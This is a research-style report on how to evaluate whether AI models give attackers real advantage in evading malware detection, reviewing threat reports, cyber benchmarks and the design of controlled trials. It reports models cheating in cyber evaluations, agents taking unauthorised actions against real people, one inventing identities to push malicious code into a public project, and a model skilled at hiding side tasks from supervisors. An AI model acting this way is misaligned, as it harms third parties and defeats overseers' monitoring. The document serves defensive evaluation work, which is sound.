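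Developing tools, the category that includes malware, became 12 per cent less common in the second half of the year, while searching for accounts on a victim's network became 8.9 per cent more common. The researchers see this as a shift from preparing attacks towards carrying them out. If the shift continues, studies that look only at model-written malware will miss a growing part of what attackers gain from AI.

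Guru and colleagues also scored each account from 0 to 100 for risk. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33 to 56 per cent between the two halves of the year, though the researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. Accounts that used the model to move through networks scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of this gap may come from the scoring method, which counts the observed or potential impact of an account's activity. The researchers say the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

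The highest-scoring actor in the study was an espionage group that Anthropic had exposed in November 2025. The group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. It stood out because it had connected the model to ordinary security-testing tools and let the model carry out many stages of an attack in sequence. Comparing the group's files with earlier malware would not have revealed the advantage it gained from this automation.

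### AI attack frameworks in the autumn of 2026

By late 2026 this kind of automation had become widely available. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), from Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, advised organisations on "agentic offensive frameworks", packages that let AI agents carry out attacks. Their developers originally intended them for testing an organisation's own defences. According to Martin, the NCSC linked that autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks to these frameworks, cheap open models and illegally resold access to commercial models.

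The NCSC said that good security practice could prevent nearly all of these attacks, which were faster and cheaper than before but neither novel nor hard to detect. The attackers benefited from AI without being stealthy, presumably because many organisations had left known weaknesses open and were not watching closely. But the NCSC was describing automated attacks in general, and did not say how many used model-written malware or whether new variants contributed to the rise.

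Artex was the most prominent of the frameworks. Attackers reportedly used it to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. GitHub, the website where many programmers publish their code, no longer hosts it, but The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 Artex control panels exposed on the internet. About 90 per cent first appeared after the removal. The number of panels doesn't measure the number of attacks, and some panels may belong to researchers or security testers. Even so, Artex appears to have spread much more widely than the Mutation Engine did, which fits the prediction that attackers adopt a technique once somebody has packaged it into a tool that automates most of the work.

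The NCSC expects AI-powered malware to become more important. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's annual review, published earlier in November, called it "highly likely" that attackers would use such malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. This forecast seems modest, since a ransomware group had already tried out Slopoly, malware that a model probably wrote. The forecast would come true even if the malware made no difference to the outcome of the attack.

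The review also said that defenders would keep a structural advantage, because they control their own networks and can decide what behaviour is acceptable there. One of the agency's technology chiefs, David Chismon, had recently warned that AI would probably help attackers more in the short term, because automated defences were not yet mature enough to rely on. The two views are compatible if defenders eventually use their control, but the review cautioned that this would take investment and clear direction.

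On 1 December the NCSC issued a stronger warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It was responding to a laboratory result, not a new wave of attacks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute, even though the institute had not planted a flaw for them to find.

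## How cyber-uplift evaluations have treated evasion

Early evaluations of AI models' hacking ability were quizzes, while recent ones have models attack simulated company networks. Most measure whether a model can break in, but few measure whether a defender would notice, so the evaluations provide little evidence about how useful malware variants are to attackers.

### From quizzes to simulated networks

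*The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, a post by Irregular, which tests models for AI developers, describes how researchers began with multiple-choice questions, then borrowed challenges from hacking competitions, and now build more complex scenarios. A multiple-choice test can show that a model knows what a behavioural detector looks for, but not that the model could get a working program past one.

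In a capture-the-flag hacking challenge, the model attacks a small isolated system and tries to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, which proves that the attack worked. Unless the designer adds a detector, a model that makes hundreds of noisy attempts scores as well as one that gets in quietly. Rodriguez and colleagues add that many challenges have a single target, whereas a company's network is much more complex.

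Uplift studies measure how much better people perform a task with a model's help. They come closest to the definition of uplift because they can include a comparison group without the model. For malware variants, that group would need access to crypting services. Participants' scores don't show whether their malware would be detected unless someone is trying to detect it.

A cyber range, a simulated network in which an attacker has to move from machine to machine, can show whether a model can sustain a long attack. *RangeFactory* (2026) used AI agents to build 1,148 ranges from 287 attack chains, and found that models were substantially better at compromising the first machines than at continuing the attack. A model can stall because it loses track of its plan, so this result is not evidence that defenders would stop it.

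Forecasting studies estimate how much a model would reduce the cost of attacks or increase their number. They could estimate the value of evasion, but only if the researchers know what evasion costs attackers now and how much of that cost the model removes.

### Google DeepMind's framework

The March 2025 framework by Rodriguez and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to connect test scores to attackers' costs. It starts with the "basket of cyber goods", the set of typical attacks whose cost they propose to track.

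To fill the basket, the researchers analysed more than 12,000 cases in which attackers had tried to use AI, along with records of other cyberattacks. Some of the attackers had asked for help adding encryption to malware or studying endpoint detection products. From these records the researchers chose seven kinds of attack:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which floods a target with traffic
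- interception of communications between two parties
- SQL injection, which sends commands to a website's database
- attacks through previously unknown software flaws
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages

The evaluators chose attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI, so their sample cannot show how much AI helps with the average attack.

The researchers then looked for each attack's bottlenecks, using case records from Google's security company Mandiant and a survey of ten Google security experts. Each expert took two attacks from a list of 13 famous ones, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds, and estimated how many days of work and how much money each stage would take a typical Google expert without AI. The researchers converted days into dollars at $500,000 a year and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it used at least 10 per cent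 of an attack's resources.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 36% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3% | $8,300 |

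A single attack can change these averages greatly. Without SolarWinds, the average cost of the final stage falls from $525,000 to $16,500. The attacks were also exceptional, so the averages are a poor guide to ordinary crime.

Weaponisation was the most common bottleneck. If a model eliminated the cost of weaponisation in an attack with the average cost breakdown, the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. But weaponisation includes both writing the malware and disguising it, and the survey did not separate the two.

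Rodriguez and colleagues list evading detection as a separate bottleneck for malware, and say that malware must be polymorphic or metamorphic to avoid signatures, sandboxes and behavioural analysis. The second claim is too broad, because defenders responded to polymorphism with emulators and behavioural detectors.

The third step is to design tests for the bottlenecks. Each test should compare the model with people or existing tools on how long a task takes, how often attempts succeed, how much expertise the user needs and how easily the user can repeat the task against other targets. In the last step, evaluators combine these measurements into a "cost differential score". A higher score means the model could do more to change the economics of attacks.

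### What the framework found in 2025

The researchers tried the framework on Gemini 2.0 Flash, at the time an experimental Google model, using 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs (now called Irregular). The model could issue up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 challenges: both of the simplest, 4 of 8 easy, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard.

The model's success rate was 40 per cent in operational security, which covered hiding from detection, avoiding attribution and adapting to defences. It was 30 per cent in malware development, 11.11 per cent in reconnaissance and 6.25 per cent in exploiting software flaws. The researchers suggested that the operational security tasks were easier because they required fewer long sequences of exactly correct commands. They concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, but evaluators had paid too little attention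 to evasion.

The percentages come from very few tasks. If each challenge belonged to exactly one group, the only split that would fit the published figures is 6 of 15 in operational security, 3 of 10 in malware development, 1 of 9 in reconnaissance and 1 of 16 in exploitation. With 15 tasks, a score of 40 per cent is consistent with a true success rate between about 16 and 68 per cent.

The limit of 30 commands may also have reduced the model's performance. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since found that raising the cap on computing power changes both the measured ability of AI agents and how fast they appear to improve.

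### Whether challenge scores can stand in for cost

Rodriguez and colleagues published a heat map of the stages where AI might reduce costs, but did not give a cost differential score for Gemini or a formula for calculating one. They had estimates of what an attack would cost a Google expert without AI. They did not measure what real attackers spend, or what the same attack would cost with the model's help.

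A success rate cannot fill this gap, because how much it helps an attacker depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a model succeeds at an evasion task 40 per cent of the time and each attempt costs $1. If the attacker can check the result in private and try again, a success costs $2.50 on average. If each failure instead alerts the victim and wastes an intrusion that cost $2,000 to prepare, the attacker has an average of 1.5 failures per success, and each success costs about $3,000.

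The score also leaves out what the attacker would otherwise pay a crypting service or a private developer. Challenge scores are still useful for comparing models on the same tasks and for identifying which stages need a proper cost study.

### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic looks for uplift in real misuse instead. Its September 2026 threat report defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker causes with AI than without it, and considers it in terms of "speed, scale, and depth". Anthropic argues that AI's main danger extends beyond exploit development, since attackers can now work faster, across more targets and with fewer resources at every stage.

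Speed and scale are fairly easy to see in its cases. One criminal attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days by adapting a single successful method. Depth is harder to define, but it seems to cover how far an attacker gets into a target or a technical problem. A group of Chinese-speaking operators used Claude for sustained research on a major intrusion-detection product and found several previously unknown flaws in it. Such flaws could help an attacker evade detection more than any number of new variants, because they are in the detector itself.

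GTG-20006's rebuild loop increased the speed of evasion, but whether it increased depth depends on how long the rebuilt malware survived. Speed and depth describe operational advantage better than a challenge score does. But Anthropic still has no comparison group of similar attackers working without AI.

### Risk thresholds and Bayesian networks

AI developers use evaluations to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared these thresholds and found that many relied only on capability tests or narrow scenarios and were weakly linked to evidence.

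The developers use different baselines for their thresholds. One of the AI company Magic's thresholds is a tenfold fall in the cost of finding unknown flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. Meta's include attacks that cost significantly less than equivalent services on the black market, and black-market prices are close to the right baseline for malware variants. Of the hacking thresholds that Jackson and colleagues list, only Anthropic's from 2025 explicitly mentions detection, referring to "hard-to-detect network intrusions".

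Jackson and colleagues propose estimating risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain factors in which each factor's probability depends on the factors that feed into it. Evaluators can combine test results, expert judgement and reports of real attacks, and update the estimate when new evidence arrives. The paper's own case study is phishing, but a simple invented example shows how the method could handle evasion.

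Suppose 60 per cent of an attacker's targets use endpoint detection and response (EDR). An attack succeeds 5 per cent of the time against those targets and 50 per cent of the time against the rest. The overall success rate is

0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.23, or 23 per cent.

A model that doubles the success rate against targets with EDR raises the overall success rate only from 23 to 26 per cent, because most successes come from targets without it. If new evidence shows that 90 per cent of targets use EDR, the same model raises the overall rate from 9.5 to 14 per cent, a relative gain of 47 per cent instead of 13. The importance of an evasion score therefore depends on the share of targets that have such defences.

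The network also makes assumptions visible, so critics can dispute a particular number. But if nobody has measured how often model-written malware gets past EDR, the 5 per cent is a guess, and the final figure may look more reliable than it is.

### Evasion scores in 2026

The short "atomic" tasks in Irregular's tests for OpenAI cover network attacks, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evasion, which means avoiding detection by existing security and monitoring tools. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* give average success rates for three successive OpenAI models.

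| Report | Model | Network attacks | Software flaws | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | 100% | 92% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 91% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 85% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% |

Evasion hardly changed between Sol and Astra, while other abilities improved sharply. Their evasion scores differ by one point, which is too small to be meaningful because Sol's score differs by five points between the two reports. On FrontierCyber, a set of attacks on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34.

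Astra solved 20 of the 22 atomic tasks at least once. It always succeeded in the two areas other than evasion, so the two tasks it never solved must have been evasion tasks. Sol solved all 22 at least once in the earlier report. Astra may therefore be more reliable than Sol at some kinds of evasion and worse at others, which the average would not show.

In 2025, Gemini did better at operational security than at exploitation. The order has now reversed, although the tasks were different and the percentages are not directly comparable. This may be because a model gets immediate feedback on whether an exploit has worked, but often gets none on whether a defender has noticed.

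Irregular has made similar comments about other models. Its *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model did worse when it had to decide quickly, and that its abilities were therefore less useful in operations "where avoiding detection is critical". Sol still had clear limitations in operational security.

A score of 52 per cent is hard to translate into risk because Irregular does not name the security tools, say how many of the 22 tasks involved evasion, or report how a human with a commercial crypter would have scored. The flat scores are evidence that models have improved more slowly at evasion than at exploitation, but models may still give attackers some help with evasion.

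Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists four tests of cyber capability (ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym) but no separate test of evading security products. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. Those tests measure whether an AI agent can hide its actions from the people supervising it, which is a different problem from hiding malware from antivirus software.

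### Simulated networks with and without defenders

AISI's ranges test much longer attacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes one called The Last Ones, a 32-step intrusion into a company network. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, the second model to do so, after Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations from Britain's AI safety agency* reports that a later version of Mythos also completed Cooling Tower, an attack on a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

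These ranges had no active defenders. AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview said that they also lacked defensive tools, and that the model was not penalised for actions that would have triggered alerts. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. A high score in these ranges shows that a model can move through a network, but a defender might have stopped it early in the attack.

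In *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a Hacker News discussion started by dgavey, a commenter quoted the institute's paper on the ranges. According to the quotation, the researchers installed a security product but did not set it to block attacks, and they counted the alerts but left them out of the overall scores. If so, the institute already had some of the data needed to compare noisy attacks with quiet ones.

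In July 2026, AISI engineers also ran a test with real defences, using several models to look for security mistakes in a copy of the institute's research platform that had the same detection systems as the original. AISI reports that one basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the agents' activity as a security event. This shows that an agent can go unnoticed without any special disguise. The test did not measure evasion skill, because its aim was to find mistakes, and the result applies only to that product, not to the more advanced monitoring system the institute also had.

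The Decoder reported that the institute planned tests with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) also adds an opponent, pairing an attacking AI agent with a defending one. The attacker receives the address of an entry point but no network map or passwords. This kind of test can measure whether an attack still succeeds when a defender responds, although a weak defending agent would make the attacker look more capable than it is.

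More realistic ranges still leave some sources of error. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators also have to check how a model reached its goal.

### How the results affect developers' decisions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. Neither condition explicitly mentions avoiding detection.

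The evidence in the card is mainly about software flaws. In one experiment, OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official version. Astra also broke the protections of an operating system within 12 hours. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so the two sets of tests support different conclusions about the best-protected systems.

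The card includes Irregular's evasion score, but Astra reached the Critical level with almost the same score as Sol, so evasion was evidently not the reason. A future model that was much better at evasion but no better at finding flaws would not meet the first condition, and would meet the second only if its stealth let it complete attacks on well-protected targets.

Anthropic's September card discusses cyber capability in a separate chapter from the evaluations under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks. The results still affected the release, because Fable 5.1 was more capable than earlier models and Anthropic therefore set the filters that block dangerous cyber requests more cautiously, accepting that they would also block some harmless ones.

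OpenAI's planning for safeguards comes closer to measuring operational advantage than its threshold does. It considers three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems that causes billions of dollars of damage. For each, the company assesses whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort needed to find flaws, write exploits, connect the steps of an attack and sustain an intrusion, which usually requires avoiding detection. A model that only made everyday malware easier to disguise could increase the total harm from cybercrime without contributing to any of these scenarios.

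## Designing an evaluation that separates novelty from operational advantage

Most published tests measure either how new a malware sample looks or whether a model can break into an unmonitored network. An evaluation of malware variants also has to cover the steps in between. At each step, it should compare the result with what the same attacker could achieve without the model.

### The ladder of outcomes

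The steps form a ladder of six outcomes, each of which supports a different claim.

| Outcome | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The sample differs from earlier ones | The model produces novelty |
| The sample works | The model produces usable variants |
| Static detection misses it at first sight | Existing signatures and file classifiers do not yet cover it |
| Static detection still misses such samples after defenders update | Defenders cannot quickly learn to recognise the method from its output |
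| Behavioural detection misses it | The variant can run on a well-protected computer |
| The attacker reaches the objective sooner or more cheaply against a defender who responds | The attacker gains an operational advantage |

The usual mistake is to measure one outcome and draw conclusions about a later one. Hortea and colleagues, for example, counted a program as a success if it worked and differed enough from earlier ones, and they deliberately left out behavioural detection. Their results are therefore much more informative about novelty than about operational advantage. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls this a question of construct validity, meaning whether a study measures the thing it draws conclusions about.

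Evaluators should check that a sample works before testing it against any detector, since broken programs can pass behavioural checks. They should also run the behavioural test on samples that static detection has already caught, to find out whether behavioural detection alone would have stopped them.

Testing detection after an update requires samples the defenders haven't seen. The evaluators could give defenders half of the samples, allow them a day or a week to respond, and then test the updated product on the other half. If the evaluators reused the first half, a product could score perfectly with a list of exact fingerprints. They also need to run the updated product on harmless programs to count its false alarms. This test measures the detection lag, and if the evaluators also time how long attackers take to replace a detected variant, they have both numbers the timing model requires.

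Measuring the last outcome requires a simulated network with a defender who can investigate alarms and shut the attacker out. The evaluators record how long the attacker takes, what the attack costs and how far it gets. A poor result may mean only that the evaluators did not get the model's best performance. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacking agent was told to be stealthy but still set off so many alerts that the defending agent noticed it easily. The paper warns that its results probably make the defender look more effective than it would be against a careful attacker.

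### What to compare the model with

None of the six outcomes shows uplift unless the evaluators know how often the attacker would have achieved it anyway. Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this difference "marginal risk". They were writing about models that anyone can download, and asked how much risk such models add to that from older technology or from models that companies keep on their own servers. Their framework has six steps, which apply to malware variants as follows:

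1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. A teenager and an intelligence agency need separate answers.
2. Describe the existing risk. Crypting services already disguise a file for a few dollars.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as behavioural detection.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk that remains.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt. The test after an update measures part of this.
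6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Those six could not show an increase in risk on their own, though Kapoor and colleagues did not conclude that they were wrong. They also assessed the use of open models to find software flaws, and judged the added risk to be low because they knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded at it. That judgement is now out of date, because by the autumn of 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was partly attributing a rise in attacks to cheap open models. The framework has lasted better, but the outdated judgement is a reason to date every estimate of uplift.

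For malware variants, evaluators could randomly assign people of similar skill to two groups. One would get existing tools and services, and the other would get the same plus the model. Taking the older tools away from the second group would be unrealistic, because an attacker who starts using a model can still pay for a crypter. It could also make a model that helps attackers appear to hinder them, if the model alone did worse than a crypter but improved the results of people who used both.

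Both groups need the same time and money, and the budget should include labour, model fees and failed attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model got further through a simulated attack the more text it was allowed to process, up to the limit of 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). If the model gets a large budget and the comparison group gets a small one, the evaluation mostly measures the difference in budgets.

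Existing criminal services are hard to include because evaluators should not pay criminals. Evaluators could instead use lawful commercial products that protect software from analysis, or collect files that crypting services have already processed. But the commercial products have a different purpose, and a collection of captured files leaves out the ones that nobody caught, which would make the criminal services look less effective than they are and exaggerate the model's uplift.

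The choice of comparison group has caused trouble in other fields too. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run studies of how AI affects people's performance, in subjects from biology to cybersecurity. Some of those studies had limited the comparison group to basic internet searches, while others had provided human experts or other software, so their estimates of uplift are not comparable. Companies' risk thresholds can have the same problem. Amazon's threshold, quoted by Jackson and colleagues, counts only uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". That baseline would exclude private crypting services unless Amazon reads "publicly available" very broadly.

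By late 2026, it was becoming unrealistic to assume that an attacker had no access to AI, so an evaluation needs two baselines. Comparing a new model with tools that do not use AI shows how much AI has changed attackers' abilities in total. Comparing it with the models attackers already have shows what releasing the new one would add. An evaluator who uses only the second baseline may miss a gradual change. If five successive models each raise the success rate by 10 per cent over the previous one, no single increase looks alarming, but together they amount to 61 per cent. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this the "boiling frog" problem.

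The participants are another source of error. Real criminals rarely volunteer, so researchers recruit students or security professionals, whose motives and skills differ. Someone who has never used a chatbot may gain little from one at first and much more after six months' practice. People in the comparison group may secretly use a model, which would make the measured uplift too small. The company that runs the model may also change it partway through the study. One expert described a cybersecurity study in which the model began refusing more requests after an update, and the researchers could no longer get the earlier version.

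### Which defences to include

Some victims are well protected and others are not, and a model may help attackers against only one kind. An evaluation could use three simulated networks: one with an out-of-date scanner, one with a current antivirus product on its default settings, and one with endpoint detection and response (EDR) software that trained staff monitor. The evaluators should publish a separate result for each network, because a single average would depend on how common each kind of victim is, which varies by country and industry and changes over time.

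*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) identifies the simulated network behind the NCSC's warning of 1 December as Zero Energy, which AISI had hardened. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) names the two models that broke into it as OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra. This is strong evidence that the models can find a way into a difficult network, but a network can have few weaknesses without anyone monitoring it. To learn whether new malware variants help, evaluators would also have to know whether a defender would have noticed the models, and whether changing their files would have made any difference.

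AISI wrote in its report on Mythos Preview that undefended networks would soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models. Evaluators who add a defender also need to measure its skill, because *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* tried two models as the defender and found that the result depended on the scenario and on how good the defender's actions were. They could, for instance, test the defender against a professional red team.

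Commercial security products complicate the comparison because they update themselves and can block activity without a person. If evaluators test one group in March and the other in April, an update in between could look like an effect of the model. They can avoid this by alternating between the groups over the same period. They should also record whether the product or the staff blocked each action, so that they know which defence worked.

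Repeating the test with one defence switched off shows how much that defence contributes. Rodriguez and colleagues propose judging defences by how much they add to the cost of an AI-assisted attack. If behavioural monitoring doubles the cost for the group with existing tools but adds nothing for the group with the model, the model has helped its group evade the monitoring, even if both groups eventually succeed equally often.

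### A worked example

In this invented example, evaluators give two groups the same budget, and each group submits 100 samples. One group uses a model, and the other uses existing tools. Each row counts the samples that passed that step and every earlier one.

| Result | Made with the model | Made with existing tools |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct from all earlier samples | 100 | 100 |
| Work | 95 | 98 |
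| Pass static checks | 60 | 55 |
| Pass behavioural checks | 6 | 6 |

An evaluator could accurately report that the model produced 100 new malware samples and that 60 of them got past antivirus scanners, which would sound alarming even though existing tools did about as well. All the samples in both groups were new, so novelty does not distinguish the groups. Five more of the model's samples than the tools' evaded static detection, but the measured uplift at the behavioural check was zero.

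Even the lead in static detection may be due to chance. With 100 samples in each group, a difference of 5 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −9 to +19 points. The model could be considerably better than existing tools at this step, or somewhat worse.

The final result is just as uncertain. Six successes in 100 give a 95 per cent interval of about 3 to 12 per cent for each group's true success rate. For the ratio between the two rates, the interval runs from about one-third to three. The evaluators measured no uplift, but a model that doubled the attacker's success rate could easily have produced the same figures.

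### How many samples are enough

The number of samples needed depends on the smallest difference that would matter. Suppose the evaluators want to be able to tell a success rate of 6 per cent from one of 12 per cent. They accept a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance of finding the difference if it exists. With *p*₁ = 0.06, *p*₂ = 0.12 and their average *p* = 0.09, the number of samples in each group is

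*n* = [1.96 √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

This gives about 356 samples per group. With 100 per group, the evaluators would have roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting that the model had doubled the success rate. For new causal claims, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter limit of 0.5 per cent on the risk of a false positive, which raises the requirement to about 604 per group.

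These figures hold only if the samples are independent, and variants of one program are not. If a behavioural rule catches one variant, it will probably catch the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of samples by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of variants made from each original program and *r*, normally between 0 and 1, measures how similar their results are. If the evaluators make ten variants from each of ten programs and *r* is 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, and their 100 samples give only about as much information as 18 independent ones. They would need almost 2,000 samples per group to match 356 independent ones. Starting from many different programs and making only one or two variants of each would be more efficient.

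Repeated runs of an AI agent can also influence one another. During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, one agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task. Later agents found and reused accounts and files it had left behind, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). An evaluator who counted those runs as independent trials would have overestimated how much evidence they provided.

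Studies with human participants can rarely reach such numbers. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, and half had 110 or fewer. Detecting the difference between 6 and 12 per cent would take 712 people across the two groups.

Measuring time or cost can require far fewer participants. Suppose the natural logarithm of completion time has a standard deviation of 1, so that someone one standard deviation slower than average takes about 2.7 times as long. About 33 people per group would then give an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had halved the time. This works best when most people finish the task. If only 6 per cent do, the evaluators could instead time each stage, which would also show where the model helped.

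*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that no objective method can determine the best number of participants for such a study, although a larger study is more likely to reveal important ways in which people and AI work together. It recommends that researchers watch participants directly as they carry out the task. Observation might show, for example, that the model writes a variant in minutes but the participant then spends two days trying to get it to run. This helps researchers find the bottleneck, but a claim that one group succeeds more often still requires enough participants.

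### Shares and counts

A success rate can stay the same while the number of successes rises. Suppose researchers record 50,000 software flaws in one year and 100,000 in the next, and attackers exploit 1.4 per cent of them in both years. The number of exploited flaws doubles from 700 to 1,400, which someone who looked only at the share might miss.

The number of exploited flaws also doesn't measure the number of attacks, because attackers may use one flaw against thousands of victims and another against a single company. They may also begin exploiting some of the second year's flaws later, which would raise that year's share.

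The same problem affects the test of malware variants. In the worked example, both groups submitted 100 samples. Suppose instead that the model is cheap enough for the group using it to make 1,000 samples on the same budget, while the other group can still make only 100. If 6 per cent of each group's samples pass every check, the group with the model has 60 usable samples and the other has 6. Even if the model's samples were half as likely to pass, its group would have 30.

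Whether 60 usable samples are worth ten times as much as 6 depends on what the attacker can do with them. If all 60 pass because of a single gap in the defences, one new detection rule stops them all. If the attacker has access to only five victims, most of the samples are surplus. Each failure may also alert a defender unless the attacker can test samples privately first, and the model's group has 940 failures to the other group's 94.

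Evaluators need to publish the share of samples that pass, the number that pass for a fixed budget, and the number of attacks that reach their objective. The last matters most to victims. The other two help explain it and let other researchers recalculate the result when prices change.

### Safe conduct and reporting

A realistic evaluation of malware has to produce some samples that evade detection, so evaluators must prevent those samples from escaping and avoid publishing a guide to making more. Only vetted people with written authorization should do the work. They should use isolated computers with invented documents and accounts, and delete the samples when they no longer need them.

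AISI's incident in July 2026 shows why isolation matters even for an experienced evaluator. The institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, giving the agents internet access and switching off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real harm.

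AISI's security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. But the behaviour had started on 25 July, and nobody had been monitoring the evaluation with purpose-built tools. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had made it appear to the agent that the task had no permitted solution. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and better checks that each task is solvable. On 1 October, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that AISI had made these changes and could resume most of its work.

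A fully disconnected test would make the malware look more dangerous than it is, because many security products send information about suspicious files to the manufacturer's online service and lose part of their protection when they cannot reach it. With the manufacturer's help, evaluators could provide a local copy of the service or allow a single monitored connection that only the security product can use.

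Evaluators should aggregate the results they publish. Readers need to know how many samples reached each step, how the comparison group did, how large the budgets were and what general kinds of defence the evaluators used. The report should leave out the samples, the requests that produced them and any list of which changes passed which product. Even a table can reveal these details if it is too finely divided. If it splits six successful samples by programming language, product and type of change, a reader may be able to work out exactly what succeeded. Evaluators can combine small categories and give the details privately to the manufacturers who can fix the problem.

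Too much secrecy would make the results impossible to check. Jackson and colleagues want the design, scoring and difficulty of evaluations to be clear and preferably open to inspection. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that developers' reports often omit whether participants had a day or a week for a task. Publishing the time limit would not help an attacker. For more sensitive material, Paskov and colleagues suggest tiered access, in which approved reviewers see more than the public. A reviewer could then confirm that the samples worked and were independent without releasing any of them.

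### The objection that realistic tests cost too much

Realistic tests are expensive and slow. Paskov and colleagues report that a rigorous study of a long task can take months or years, by which time the model may have changed or the original question may no longer matter. Repeating the study on the next model would require recruiting new participants. Tests that use AI agents instead of people are quicker, but *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* notes that running the agents still costs a significant amount. A developer that releases several models a year could reasonably object that the results would always describe a model it had already replaced.

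Cheap preliminary tests can reduce this problem by showing which models need a full test. If a full test costs $500,000, giving it to ten models would cost $5 million. If a $5,000 preliminary test of all ten shows that only three do noticeably better than existing models, and only those three get the full test, the total would be $1.55 million.

Preliminary tests should compare the cost of each usable sample with the price of a crypting service. The success rate alone can understate the risk. A model whose samples work only 3 per cent of the time still produces a working one about every 33 attempts, which may cost very little if the attacker can check them automatically. A model that does poorly on this test may still pose other risks, because it can help an attacker without writing any malware.

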